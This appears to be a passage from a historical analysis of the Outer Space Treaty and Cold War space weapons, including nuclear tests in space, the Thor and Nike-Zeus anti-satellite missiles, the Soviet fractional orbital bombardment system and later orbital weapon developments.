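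World opinion mattered more to Washington, which was trying to present itself as the more responsible power in space. Three thousand people protested in Tokyo after the 1962 series began in April, and police arrested more than 300 demonstrators at the American embassy in London. The British astronomer Bernard Lovell called Starfish Prime "one of the most clumsy and dangerous experiments ever devised". Over 700 leading British scientists asked their government for open discussion of future space experiments with the people whose research they might affect. Buono thinks this criticism gave Kennedy another reason to negotiate.

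Still, most people who wanted a test ban were thinking about radioactive fallout from atmospheric explosions. Governments had discussed such a ban since 1955, before anyone had launched a satellite. They had repeatedly failed to agree on inspections, which the United States thought necessary to catch secret underground tests. The Cuban missile crisis then made agreement more urgent. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests, a proposal he had rejected the year before, and the negotiations that followed in Moscow took ten days.

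Space was easy to include in the 1963 test ban because both sides thought they could detect explosions there with their own instruments. Negotiators did not have to settle whether the harm to satellites was serious enough to justify a separate treaty. Buono writes that when the ban entered into force, commentators celebrated relief from fallout and the arms race, and few dwelt on space. The agreement to stop tests in the atmosphere was therefore part of the reason nuclear explosions in space ended.

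### What the treaty added to self-interest

The moratorium that began in 1958 is a useful comparison because it also covered space but rested only on public statements. It held for almost three years. In July 1961, Khrushchev told his nuclear scientists that the international situation had worsened and that the Soviet Union was behind in testing. The Soviet Union carried out more than thirty tests in the three months after it ended the moratorium, including K-1 and K-2. Relations between the superpowers were bad again in the early 1980s, but neither resumed exploding weapons in space.

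The treaty was easier to keep than the moratorium, however, because it allowed weapons laboratories to go on testing underground. By 1963 both countries had also just completed a large series of tests. Countries usually keep a less demanding promise for longer, so the comparison does not prove that the treaty outlasted the moratorium because it was a signed agreement.

Projecting the earlier trend doesn't settle how much the treaty changed, because the result depends on the baseline. The nine explosions in space between 1958 and 1962 came in two bursts, one in 1958 and the other from October 1961 to late 1962. Their average of almost two a year would suggest that the treaty prevented many more. But neither government had exploded a weapon in space for about nine months before signing, and if we take that pause as the baseline, the treaty prevented none.

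Further tests would still have been useful, because both superpowers were developing missile defences that would use nuclear explosions high above the ground. Unlike the Soviet series, the American series of 1962 had not included flying a missile through an explosion, so American engineers had a reason to want another test. Not every explosion in space would have made it unusable for satellites. None of these histories mentions a satellite that the Argus bombs disabled, although there were few in orbit to damage. A government concerned only about its own satellites could have kept testing small bombs at low altitudes, but the treaty bans those tests too.

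The Senate vote also suggests that the treaty took away something people valued. It passed 80 to 19, whereas no senator voted against the space or seabed treaties. Much of the opposition probably concerned testing in the atmosphere, which mattered far more to the weapons laboratories than testing in space. Historians have not identified any space test that either government cancelled because of the treaty. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the treaty made a lasting halt more likely, but not that it prevented any definite number of explosions.

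France and China did not sign the test ban and kept testing in the atmosphere, but neither exploded a weapon in space. This is some evidence that governments had little need for such tests. However, neither country was building a nuclear missile defence like the one that led the Soviet Union to conduct the K series, so they had less to learn from testing in space.

### Two missiles for destroying satellites

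The effects that alarmed scientists also appealed to officers who wanted to destroy satellites. A missile flying straight up from the ground would be near its target for only a moment. The guidance systems of the early 1960s could not reliably hit a satellite, but a nuclear warhead could destroy one without a direct hit.

The Army adapted Nike-Zeus, a missile it was developing to intercept other missiles. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, approved Program 505, as the project was called, in May 1962, two months before Starfish Prime. A year later a Nike-Zeus passed close to a target in orbit. In June 1963 McNamara ordered the Army to keep one missile ready on Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific, so that he could telephone an order to destroy a satellite. But the missile could climb to only about 280 km, by Chun's figures.

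The Air Force proposed a similar use for its Thor missile in February 1962, and later used the results of Starfish Prime to strengthen its case. In November, McNamara approved the project, which became known as Program 437. Kennedy wanted the system as soon as possible, even though the CIA did not think foreign satellites posed a major threat. The project was cheap because the Air Force already had spare Thors, launch pads on Johnston Island and a satellite-tracking network.

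An attack would have begun with tracking stations measuring the target's orbit. *Memorandum From the Secretary of Defense's Assistant for Atomic Energy (Howard)*, a status report written for the White House in January 1964, gives about 36 hours for this step. Chun gives six to twelve hours, which probably reflects later improvements. Controllers would then calculate where the missile could meet the satellite, and the crew would prepare two Thors in case one failed. The launch had to come within a five-second window. The warhead, which had a yield of about a megaton, was expected to destroy anything within five miles.

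The Air Force declared its Thor anti-satellite system ready after four test launches in early 1964. All four carried dummy warheads, and three succeeded, according to *Antisatellite Systems*, an Air Force history. By June, two armed Thors were on alert. *The History of US Antisatellite Weapon Systems* counts sixteen test launches of the Thor system between 1964 and 1970 and at least eight of the Army's system, none of which involved a nuclear explosion.

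The test ban made a live nuclear test illegal, but it did little to hinder Program 437. The Starfish Prime test had already used a Thor to launch the same type of warhead into space from Johnston Island, and had shown what the explosion did to satellites. The main remaining task was to show that the missile could reach a particular satellite at the right moment, which could be done with a dummy warhead.

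### A small hedge against orbital bombs

By October 1963, when the superpowers promised not to station nuclear weapons in orbit, McNamara and Kennedy had already decided to build both systems. They did not cancel either one afterwards. Kennedy said at the time that the United States would have to take its own precautions, since nobody could inspect Soviet satellites. A later Air Force secretary recalled that McNamara also wanted to be able to respond in kind if the Soviet Union interfered with American satellites.

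The interceptors offered very limited protection. Johnston Island had only two launch pads, and Chun writes that crews needed at least fifteen days to prepare the site for another mission. Engineers put the chance of a successful interception at about 70 per cent with one missile and a little over 80 per cent with two. The system might have destroyed one or two bombs, but it could not have stopped a large orbital force. If Cyrus Vance was right to dismiss the threat from a few hidden bombs, the only attack the system might have stopped was one that hardly mattered militarily.

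A few bombs in orbit might still have mattered politically, which would explain why Kennedy wanted a way to respond. President Johnson revealed the anti-satellite weapons in September 1964, during an election campaign in which his opponent, Barry Goldwater, had accused him of being soft on defence. General John McConnell, the Air Force chief of staff, later said that the announcement was meant partly to counter "a psychological threat" to the country. Two missiles could serve that purpose even if they would have achieved little in a war.

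The United States also had a reason not to build more. George Kistiakowsky, who succeeded Killian as Eisenhower's science adviser, had opposed anti-satellite missiles because he thought satellites were far more important to the United States than to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union could learn much of what it wanted to know about America from the open press. A larger American force might have encouraged Moscow to build one too, and the United States had more to lose if both sides could attack satellites.

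Program 437 also briefly gave the Air Force a way to inspect Soviet satellites. The Air Force replaced the warhead on some Thors with a camera, and in early 1966 it photographed an American rocket body in orbit and recovered the film. It then planned to photograph a Soviet satellite, but the Joint Chiefs and the intelligence agencies rejected the flight as too provocative, partly because Soviet observers might mistake the launch for a nuclear attack. The Air Force cancelled the camera missions that November. Photographs of a satellite's exterior could not have proved that it carried no bomb.

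### Why the space treaty allowed them

The Outer Space Treaty did not prohibit either interceptor, because neither would have stationed a nuclear weapon in space. A Thor was kept on the ground at Johnston Island and, if fired, would have climbed to its target and exploded without entering orbit. The treaty permits ICBMs for much the same reason. *ASAT Arms Control*, a 1985 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, confirms that the treaty also permits "pop up" interceptors like these.

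The treaty would have prohibited the same warhead on a satellite waiting in orbit for its target. This was a small sacrifice for the Pentagon, because American engineers already preferred interceptors launched from the ground. In October 1963 the Pentagon's research director, Harold Brown, said that, for a rocket of a given size, a ground-launched interceptor would be more accurate and carry a heavier load than one based in space.

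Firing a nuclear interceptor in a test would have broken the test ban. It is less clear whether firing one in war would have done so. A reconnaissance office memorandum of March 1972, quoted in The Space Review's *Dark territory*, took the view that it would, but the Kennedy administration had assured the Senate in 1963 that the ban would not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war. The memorandum's stronger objection was that using the weapon would "seriously damage or disable much of the U.S. space inventory".

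### Why the United States retired them

Program 505 ended first. Chun writes that McNamara decided to give it up in 1964, while *The History of US Antisatellite Weapon Systems* says the missiles remained until 1967. There was little reason to pay for both systems, because the Thor could reach higher and carry a larger warhead.

In a statement to Congress on arms control for the 1980 budget year, the US government said that Program 437 had been a response to Soviet threats to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. It said it had retired the system because the Soviet Union never deployed such weapons (and the Outer Space Treaty prohibited their use), and because an explosion would probably have damaged American satellites as well as the target.

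This is some of the best evidence that the treaty influenced a military programme, but it has weaknesses. The statement mentions the treaty only in brackets, after the absence of the threat. It was also written at least three years after the system closed, to explain weapons policy in terms of arms control, which gave its authors a reason to mention a treaty.

Chun's history gives more practical reasons. The Vietnam War took money and people from the programme, and the Thors were ageing on open pads beside the sea. In 1969 the Air Force decided to end the programme by mid-1973, but in May 1970 David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered a faster shutdown. From then on, the Air Force would need thirty days to prepare an attack. A hurricane wrecked the launch site in August 1972, and the programme formally ended on 1 April 1975.

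These explanations are compatible. Budget cuts explain why officials looked for something to close, but not why they thought they could do without this weapon. Thirty days to ready the Thors would have been dangerously long if officials had expected the Soviet Union to put bombs in orbit without warning. They may have been confident because of the treaty, the long-standing view that such bombs were poor weapons, or both. The Soviet Union had meanwhile tested a missile that briefly entered orbit on its way to a target, but the Thors could not have been ready in time to stop it.

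## The Soviet orbital missile deployed after the Outer Space Treaty

The Soviet Union tested a missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead into orbit while it was negotiating the Outer Space Treaty, and deployed it after the treaty entered into force. Americans called it a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) because it would come down before completing a circuit of the Earth. The missile is hard to reconcile with the sceptics' view that nobody wanted the weapons the treaty banned, because a superpower paid for one so similar, but defenders also have to explain why the treaty did not stop it. The treaty seems to have had little influence on the missile, which did not need to stay in orbit to reach its target.

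### A way around American radar

American early-warning radars faced north in the 1960s, because the shortest route for a Soviet missile lay over the Arctic. An ICBM climbs to about 1,300 km, where a radar can detect it from roughly 3,700 km away. FOBS would have flown at only about 160 km. Because the Earth curves, a radar can detect an object at that height only within about 1,400 km, which the object covers in three minutes. The missile could also fly south over Antarctica and approach from a direction the radars did not cover. Nobody could work out its target until a braking rocket fired, about 800 km and three minutes before impact, according to the Department of Defense's *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967).

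McNamara added that FOBS could arrive up to ten minutes sooner than an ICBM, but this can be true only of the northern route. The southern route covers about three-quarters of an orbit, and a full orbit takes about 88 minutes, so a missile going that way would take over an hour, about twice as long as an ICBM. It would surprise the United States only if nobody detected the launch.

To fly the low path, the rocket had to carry a smaller warhead, as with any weapon sent into orbit. McNamara put the warhead at one to three megatons. The weapon would also have been inaccurate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War* (2005) reports that half the warheads would have missed by more than three miles (about 5 km). Gyűrösi's *The Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System Program* (2010) gives 1.1 km, which would have made the weapon much more dangerous.

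McNamara thought FOBS was too inaccurate to destroy American missiles in their silos. He expected the Soviet Union to aim it at the 40 or so bases of the American bomber force, whose crews needed warning to get their aircraft into the air. Other American planners thought it might destroy command centres around Washington before anyone could order retaliation.

Colonel Robert Ginsburgh, on the National Security Council staff, suggested another use, which he called "pindown". A series of nuclear explosions over the United States would keep American missiles in their silos until Soviet ICBMs, and later bombers, could take over the attack. In *Further Thoughts on FOBS*, Ginsburgh (1967) imagined one launch every two minutes for about 35 minutes, which would take 18 missiles. The Soviet Union later built 18 silos, though this may be a coincidence.

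Spurgeon Keeny, Ginsburgh's colleague on the staff, did not believe that Soviet leaders would try this. The explosions would have to continue for up to ten hours and would use up much of the Soviet ICBM force, while American bombers and submarines remained free to retaliate. Ginsburgh accepted that a surprise attack was unlikely but maintained that the decision to build FOBS was "not militarily irrational". His argument counts against the claim that nuclear weapons in orbit were useless to everyone, but it applies only to a weapon that would spend about an hour in orbit.

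### Three designs that predated the ban

In March 1962 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet missiles could fly "not only over the North Pole, but in the opposite direction, too". Three Soviet designers worked on rival versions of such a missile. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, Vladimir Chelomei's project began in March 1961. Sergei Korolev, the leading designer of the Soviet space programme, began developing his in April 1962, and the government approved Mikhail Yangel's the same month.

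In 1965 the Soviet missile forces chose Yangel's R-36-O, a version of a very large ICBM, and stopped the other two projects, though FAS says Korolev's missile ended in 1964, before it had flown. The Soviet Union still paraded Korolev's missile through Red Square, and Gyűrösi writes that Western analysts were convinced it was in service.

Test flights of the R-36-O began in December 1965. One took place on 25 January 1967, two days before the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature. By November 1967 the United States had tracked 11 launches in 14 months, according to Time's *The Space Bomb*. The Soviet Union began deploying the missile in 1968 and activated the first unit on 25 August 1969, at silos near the Tyuratam test range in Kazakhstan.

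All three projects were under way before the UN resolution of October 1963. Soviet leaders therefore accepted the ban twice, in 1963 and 1967, while funding missiles that would put nuclear weapons into orbit during a war, and evidently thought they could do both.

### Whether part of an orbit counts

Article IV of the treaty forbids parties to "place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons". McNamara announced the Soviet tests on 3 November 1967, less than four weeks after the treaty entered into force. When a reporter asked about the treaty, he answered that the Soviet Union had agreed not to place warheads "in full orbit", so a fractional orbit was not a violation.

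Edward Welsh, who ran the staff of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, a White House advisory body, pointed out the next day that the word "full" does not appear in Article IV. He argued that an object is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to circle the Earth, even if it is brought down before it does so. The physics of the test flights supports him. An analysis sent to Welsh that October gave the flights an orbital period of 87.8 minutes, so the payload would have completed a circuit if its braking rocket had not fired.

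Keeny made a better case in a memorandum of 8 November, filed with *Further Thoughts on FOBS*. He argued that the treaty prohibits putting nuclear weapons in orbit but not developing or testing a missile that could do so, and that there was no evidence that any test had carried a warhead. He also argued that the treaty's purpose was to stop governments from stationing weapons overhead in peacetime as a "terror or blackmail threat". FOBS would wait on the ground like an ICBM and carry its warhead into space only in a war.

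The lack of evidence for a warhead was weak reassurance, because the United States still had no way to check for one. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit* reports that the Joint Chiefs had complained about this in September 1966. But the Soviet Union had little reason to risk a live warhead, since a dummy would test the missile just as well.

The Soviet missile could also orbit the Earth several times. Keeny worried that McNamara, by stressing whether the missile completed an orbit, had implied that a longer flight would break the treaty even with no warhead aboard. The State Department nevertheless adopted McNamara's criterion. On 10 November it told American embassies that even a FOBS test with a live warhead would be legal, because the warhead would not complete an orbit.

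The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* argues that the treaty would even allow a weapon that circled the Earth several times, if a government launched it as an act of war without stationing it in orbit beforehand. This is hard to reconcile with the text, which bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit and makes no exception for wartime.

### Why the United States accepted it

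Some State Department officials agreed with Welsh that the treaty was not limited to full orbits, but their superiors overruled them. According to *Bombs in orbit*, the main reason was that the Johnson administration needed Soviet help to finish the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered far more important.

Keeny also wanted to protect the space treaty. In a statement drafted for Senator John Cooper, he warned that unprovable accusations would make the treaty look like a tool for scoring political points. *FOBS, MOBS* attributes this statement to McNamara and suggests that Washington also wanted to protect its own nuclear interceptors. That motive is less convincing, because the interceptors would not have entered orbit, and the United States could have condemned FOBS without casting doubt on them.

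The administration also kept its own options open. McNamara said American civilian and military leaders had examined FOBS some years earlier and agreed they did not need it. The cable to embassies repeated this, but added that the United States would "in no way" feel constrained by the treaty if it changed its mind. As Washington read the treaty, only a lack of interest kept the United States from building FOBS.

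Senator Henry Jackson thought the Soviet Union had broken the spirit of the treaty, if not its substance. *Soviet Orbital Bomb*, a news report from November 1967, says that many key members of Congress privately rejected McNamara's calm view of the weapon. A West German disarmament official asked American diplomats why Washington had volunteered that FOBS was legal.

McNamara had a political reason to stay calm. Members of Congress were pressing him to build a much larger missile defence than the limited one against China that he had just announced. A congressional statement from that year, *The Orbital Bombing System*, used FOBS to argue for a defence covering every direction. In his memorandum to President Johnson before the announcement, McNamara wrote that the information was already leaking and that he would rather release it than have it "dragged from us".

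### Whether the treaty failed

In January 1968 The Harvard Crimson's *Nuclear Weapons and Outer Space* accepted that FOBS was technically legal but said the treaty was "already crumbling" and warned that permanently orbiting warheads might be only a matter of time. Stein (2026), in *Taking LEO Off the Board*, thinks that FOBS violated the spirit of the treaty and that the United States chose to overlook the violation.

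The treaty's drafters aimed to prevent governments from keeping nuclear weapons in orbit. The Crimson's prediction was wrong on this point, and Buono writes that the Soviet Union gave up FOBS "having never orbited a warhead". The treaty did fail if its purpose was to keep nuclear weapons from passing through space in a war, but the drafters had not attempted that, since they left thousands of ICBMs alone.

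### Whether it shaped the missile

Even without the treaty, the Soviet Union would have had two military reasons to keep FOBS flights short. McNamara said that sending the weapon round several times would expose it to attack and give the United States more warning, as well as break an agreement. Evading radar also required only part of an orbit. Defenders of the treaty could argue that without it the Soviet Union would have built a weapon that stayed in orbit, and that FOBS was the most the treaty allowed. These military considerations and the dates of the three projects count against that argument.

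The test flights ended just short of a full circuit of the Earth, and geography is a simpler explanation for this than the treaty. The rockets flew east from Tyuratam and came down at Kapustin Yar, a test range to its west in southern Russia. A country that wanted to recover its test vehicles on its own territory would have chosen much the same path even without the treaty.

The legally convenient name "fractional" seems to have been American, so it is not good evidence of Soviet caution either. Air & Space Forces Magazine says Moscow used the word so that the weapon would appear to comply, but in the Department of Defense transcript McNamara introduces it as "what we call" a fractional orbital bombardment system.

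The treaty may still have discouraged longer orbital flights. According to Keeny, the Soviet Union had a missile that could have kept a warhead in orbit for several circuits, but it is not known to have used the missile that way. The treaty could explain this, but so could Soviet officers agreeing with McNamara that longer flights had no advantage. A Soviet order rejecting longer flights because of the treaty would settle the question, but historians have not found one.

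### Whether better sensors made it pointless

The United States had been preparing for a weapon like FOBS since at least 1964, when McNamara first spoke publicly about over-the-horizon radar, which could detect a rocket soon after launch from far beyond the range of ordinary radar. Keeny reported that it had detected 105 of 109 launches. For a type of missile that resembled FOBS, it had detected 18 of 20 launches by day but only 13 of 18 at night. Ginsburgh thought this too unreliable, and expected FOBS to be most dangerous before mid-1970, when satellites that could detect the heat of a launch were due to enter service.

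Once the United States could detect launches, the long southern route gave it more warning than an ordinary ICBM attack would. New radars on the American coasts later covered other approaches. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union equipped its submarines with better missiles, which could strike from near the coast without flying the long southern route.

These changes help to explain why the Soviet Union never built more than 18 silos. Eighteen single-warhead missiles could not have destroyed 40 bomber bases, so FOBS was never a serious answer to the threat McNamara thought had inspired it. The changes do not explain why the Soviet Union kept the missiles until the 1980s, long after Ginsburgh's period of danger was over. *FOBS, MOBS* suggests it kept them to trade away in arms talks.

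### What SALT II added

SALT II, the second US–Soviet strategic arms agreement, signed in 1979, closed the gap in the Outer Space Treaty. It barred both countries from developing, testing or deploying systems for placing nuclear weapons in Earth orbit, and explicitly counted fractional orbital missiles (FOBS) among them. The two governments thus adopted something close to Welsh's view, which Washington had rejected twelve years earlier.

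SALT II also required the Soviet Union to destroy 12 of the 18 silos and allowed it to convert the other six. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but both countries informally followed its terms. The Soviet Union began dismantling the silos in 1982 and took the last missile off duty in February 1983, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports.

The agreement probably affected when the Soviet Union retired the missiles, but the Soviet Union gave up very little by accepting it. More importantly, it put an explicit ban on fractional-orbit weapons into an arms control text. The 1991 START treaty repeated the ban in binding form, but START expired in 2009 and no treaty now in force contains it.

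### China's test and Russia's Sarmat

In the summer of 2021 China tested a weapon that followed a similar path but released a hypersonic glide vehicle, an unpowered craft that steers through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. The vehicle missed its target by 24 miles, according to The National Interest's *Before China's Orbital Missile Test, the Soviets Had Their Own ‘Fractional’ Orbital*. China's foreign ministry said the test was civilian.

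A vehicle that can steer after leaving orbit could correct the inaccuracy that limited the Soviet missile. Stein thinks China is close to having an accurate system. China's 2021 test missed by several times more than even the worst figure for FOBS, so it does not support that view, but it was an early attempt with a new technology.

Stein regards Russia's large ICBM, Sarmat, as a revival of FOBS and reports that Russia tested it in May 2026. When President Putin presented the missile in March 2018, an animation showed it travelling the long way round the globe. The State Department accused Russia of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles but did not mention Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty.

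The US government now treats fractional orbital weapons as a growing threat. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that by 2035 China could have up to 60 of them and Russia 12. The agency published the estimate in support of Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence, so it had a reason to emphasise the danger.

Missile defence also gives Russia and China a stronger motive to build orbital missiles than the Soviet Union had. The Soviet designs were several years older than Safeguard, the American missile defence of the late 1960s that Stein says Moscow built FOBS to overcome. Their main advantage was surprise, which satellites have largely removed. But a southern approach may still avoid defences built to face north, even if the United States sees the launch. If China or Russia deploys such a weapon, it can defend the weapon's legality with the argument McNamara made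 in 1967.

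## What military activity the Outer Space Treaty left permitted

The Outer Space Treaty bans weapons of mass destruction from orbit and military activity from the Moon. Sceptics say governments drew these limits to avoid restricting anything their armed forces valued. They are largely right about 1967, since the treaty stopped no military space programme that either superpower is known to have been funding. But it also gave spy satellites a legal right to fly over other countries, which neither side had been sure the other would respect. Governments have since begun funding conventional weapons in orbit, which the treaty never banned.

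### Where the word "peaceful" applies

Article IV requires only that the Moon and other celestial bodies be used "exclusively for peaceful purposes". Its ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit does not include those words, so the article does not require satellites to be used peacefully.

Article IV of the treaty requires "peaceful" use of the Moon but not of orbit. This mattered because governments disagreed about what "peaceful" meant. Durkee (2025) explains in *International Space Law Under the Trump Administration* that it could mean non-military or merely non-aggressive. The stricter meaning fits the Moon better, because the article also bans military bases and manoeuvres there. If the drafters had applied the word to orbit as well, they would have had to outlaw spy satellites or accept a weaker meaning for the Moon.

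"Weapons of mass destruction" is also a narrow term. Arthur Goldberg, the chief American negotiator, told senators it covered weapons that could cause "the same type of catastrophe that a nuclear weapon could lead to". Guns, conventional explosives and lasers for destroying satellites fall far short of that.

Gallagher and Steinbruner reject the idea that states may do anything Article IV does not forbid. Article III requires them to follow international law in space, including the UN Charter, so an unprovoked attack on a satellite would be illegal whatever the weapon. But the Charter restricts the use of force rather than the possession of weapons, and it preserves the right of self-defence. Article IX requires governments to consult others before doing anything that might cause harmful interference, but its wording is too vague to be of much use against anti-satellite weapons, according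 to *ASAT Arms Control*.

### What the superpowers were doing in 1967

Within three years of Sputnik, the United States had launched its first satellites for photography, weather forecasting, navigation, communications, missile warning and intercepting signals. The table shows how far these and other military uses of space had developed by January 1967, when the treaty opened for signature.

| Military activity | Stage by January 1967 | Under the treaty |
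|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance, navigation and communications satellites | Deployment | Allowed |
| Early-warning satellites | Test | Allowed |
| ICBMs passing through space | Deployment | Allowed |
| Nuclear anti-satellite missiles based on the ground | Deployment | Allowed |
| Soviet orbital missile (FOBS) | Test | Allowed, as Washington read the text |
| American crewed military station | Funded development | Allowed |
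| Soviet non-nuclear satellite interceptor | Probably funded development | Allowed |
| Non-nuclear missile interceptors in orbit | Concept study | Allowed |
| Nuclear bombs stationed in orbit | Concept study | Banned |
| Military base on the Moon | Concept study | Banned |

The entry for the Soviet interceptor is an inference from its first test in 1968, since engineers are unlikely to have designed and built such a complicated weapon in less than two years. The entry for nuclear bombs in orbit is more certain for the United States than for the Soviet Union, which was testing a rocket that could put a warhead into orbit.

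The treaty allowed non-nuclear missile interceptors in orbit, even though nobody was building them. The Air Force had studied such a system, called BAMBI, among the many ideas for space weapons that *The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons* dates to roughly 1957 to 1963. Banning it would probably have restricted military plans about as little as banning orbital bombs did. Negotiators left it legal, which suggests that a lack of military interest was not enough to produce a ban. Orbital bombs had the further drawbacks of frightening the public and threatening to make every satellite look aggressive.

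### Crewed military stations

The Manned Orbiting Laboratory (MOL) is the clearest example of a valued programme that the treaty permitted. McNamara announced this small Air Force space station in December 1963, on the day he cancelled Dyna-Soar, and President Johnson approved its full development in August 1965. Two officers were to spend about 30 days in orbit. The station's main purpose was to photograph the Soviet Union with a large secret camera, though the public heard mostly about experiments. In November 1966, as negotiators were finishing the treaty, the Air Force launched an unmanned mock-up of the station.

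The treaty allowed the Manned Orbiting Laboratory (MOL), a planned American military station, in orbit, though it would have banned a base on the Moon with the same crew and camera. By June 1969 the programme had cost well over a billion dollars. The Nixon administration cancelled it that month because the Vietnam War was straining the budget and unmanned satellites could do much of the work, and the treaty played no part in the decision.

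The Soviet Union went further and flew three military stations, known as Almaz, between 1973 and 1977. It disguised them by calling them Salyut, like its civilian stations. The first failed before a crew could board it, but cosmonauts used the other two for reconnaissance. One of these, Salyut 3, carried a rapid-fire cannon adapted from an aircraft gun, apparently for defence against American spacecraft. Soviet controllers reportedly fired it remotely in January 1975, after the crew had left. The treaty allowed the gun in orbit because it was a conventional weapon, though it would have prohibited testing it on the Moon.

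The Soviet Union abandoned its crewed Almaz stations by the end of the 1970s. Both superpowers thus gave up on crewed military stations, although the treaty permitted them. Military projects in space can fail without a ban, so the absence of a banned weapon is not proof that the treaty prevented it.

### Spy satellites and the ban on orbital bombs

Many historians see a bargain at the centre of the space treaty, in which the Soviet Union tolerated spy satellites and both sides gave up bombs in orbit. American interest in such a bargain predated the satellites. In 1950 Paul Kecskemeti of RAND argued that the United States would have to prepare politically for satellite reconnaissance as carefully as it prepared the technology. He expected Soviet leaders to see the loss of secrecy as a serious violation of their sovereignty. But at first they would be unable to shoot the satellites down, so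 they could only protest, attack ground stations or start a total war.

Eisenhower's government followed this advice. According to Gallagher and Steinbruner, it chose to launch a scientific satellite first, although a military one would have been ready sooner, to set a precedent that satellites were allowed to pass over other countries. Sputnik set that precedent first. Donald Quarles, the Pentagon official who forbade planning for orbital bombs, said in October 1957 that the Soviets had "done us a good turn, unintentionally".

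The treaty made this precedent law. A country controls the airspace above its territory and may force down a foreign aircraft, as the Soviet Union had done with an American U-2 in 1960. But under Articles I and II, all states are free to use space and none can own any part of it. A satellite can therefore pass over any country without permission, even if it carries a camera. Gallagher and Steinbruner argue that the United States accepted other obligations to secure this right, such as liability for damage and a commitment, proposed by Brazil, to use space for the benefit of all countries.

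It is less clear that the Soviet Union accepted spy satellites in return for the ban on bombs, though the two concessions came at about the same time and each made the other easier. When President de Gaulle asked about cameras in Soviet satellites in May 1960, Khrushchev said he objected to aircraft flying over his country, not to satellites. Soviet diplomats later took a much harder line, but largely dropped it by the summer of 1963, when their country had spy satellites of its own. Having those satellites is enough to explain the change without any bargain.

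The 1972 agreements on strategic arms later gave reconnaissance satellites explicit protection. They prohibited interference with "national technical means" of verification, which both sides understood to include these satellites. *ASAT Arms Control* points out that the rule protected only satellites used to check those agreements and did not stop either side from building weapons that could destroy them.

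### Whether the bargain restrained anyone

A state that gives up something worthless to protect something valuable is not restraining itself, but if the bargain works, it may restrain the other side, which now has to leave the valuable thing alone. Whether the treaty did this depends on what the Soviet Union would otherwise have done to American satellites, and historians disagree about that. Gerald Steinberg, whom Gallagher and Steinbruner cite, thought Soviet threats to shoot down spy satellites were credible because Soviet missiles had brought down the U-2. A 1958 American intelligence estimate gave the possibility little weight. By 1967 the Soviet Union would also have risked losing its own satellites in return, so the treaty probably prevented few attacks, if any.

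The right to fly overhead also covered Soviet spy satellites, which the treaty gave the same legal protection as American ones. The United States thereby gave up a legal claim to block them, as some of its officers had wanted to do. In 1957 General James Gavin of the Army told senators that he wanted both American reconnaissance satellites and a weapon to stop any other country from flying them over the United States or its allies. A few years later some Americans proposed a policy of "space denial". These proposals had little support from civilian leaders, who thought American satellites were worth more than the secrets Soviet ones could collect.

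*The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons* asks whether a government that holds back anti-satellite weapons to protect its own satellites is practising arms control or simply making its armed forces as effective as possible. It suggests that the two may be identical. I think they can be, because the motive does not change how many weapons the government builds. But the motive matters when judging whether a treaty restrained that government. Concern for American satellites had already led Eisenhower's science adviser to oppose anti-satellite missiles, so the United States could have held back without a treaty.

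The military satellites that the treaty protected have also become far more useful in war, and modern armed forces depend on many of them. The early spy satellites helped each superpower count the other's missiles, which may have made both less fearful. Satellites now guide missiles, aircraft and ships to their targets. Koplow's *Deterrence as the MacGuffin* quotes William Lynn, a deputy secretary of defense, as saying that without space systems "many of our most important military advantages evaporate". Durkee reports that governments have put more than 3,000 satellites with military purposes into orbit.

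### Non-nuclear weapons against satellites

Armed forces began trying to reach satellites well before the treaty. In 1959 an American bomber launched a missile called Bold Orion that passed within 20 miles of the satellite Explorer VI. Only a nuclear warhead could have destroyed the satellite from that distance. The Soviet interceptor tested from 1968 did not need a nuclear warhead. A rocket placed it in orbit, where it manoeuvred close to its target over one or more orbits, then exploded and sprayed the target with fragments. Article IV did not prohibit placing the interceptor in orbit because it was a conventional weapon.

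The Soviet Union tested this system about 20 times by 1982, with a pause in the early 1970s. In March 1977 President Carter suggested that both countries agree not to arm satellites or destroy observation satellites, which would have closed much of the gap in the treaty. The same month, the Pentagon announced that it was speeding up its military space programmes, and the talks that followed failed. In 1985 an American fighter destroyed an old American satellite with a small missile that hit it directly.

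China, India and Russia have since destroyed their own satellites in tests. The four countries' tests have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit, according to Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026). But in current wars, armed forces have used only methods that do not destroy satellites, such as jamming.

Other activity is harder to classify, because a satellite that can approach another to inspect or refuel it could also damage it. The Secure World Foundation describes many close approaches by Russia's Luch satellite and a probable Chinese refuelling experiment in 2025. It also reports that China may have a new ground-launched interceptor. France, Germany, India and Japan have shown interest in "bodyguard" satellites, which would protect other spacecraft but could also attack them. *Space security governance* (Raju 2026),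 a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook, notes that international law contains no explicit duty to announce a close approach to another satellite or to keep a minimum distance. American officials said in 2025 that China was practising "dogfighting" in space, but Raju points out that all five spacecraft involved were Chinese and that nothing showed they were preparing for combat.

### Missile interceptors in orbit

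Conventional weapons, which the treaty did not ban from orbit, are a rough check on what the nuclear ban achieved. If the law was the main thing keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit, we might expect governments to have stationed conventional ones there instead. No state has done so openly, and Raju writes that an American plan for interceptors in orbit would be the first open deployment of weapons there. This favours the sceptics, because it suggests that orbit was a poor place to keep weapons.

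The comparison is imperfect, however. The ABM Treaty banned missile defences in orbit from 1972 to 2002, and a conventional bomb does too little damage to justify the cost of putting it in space. *ASAT Arms Control* also found that many governments and members of the public opposed any weapon in space, which made developing one diplomatically damaging. The Outer Space Treaty may have strengthened that opposition.

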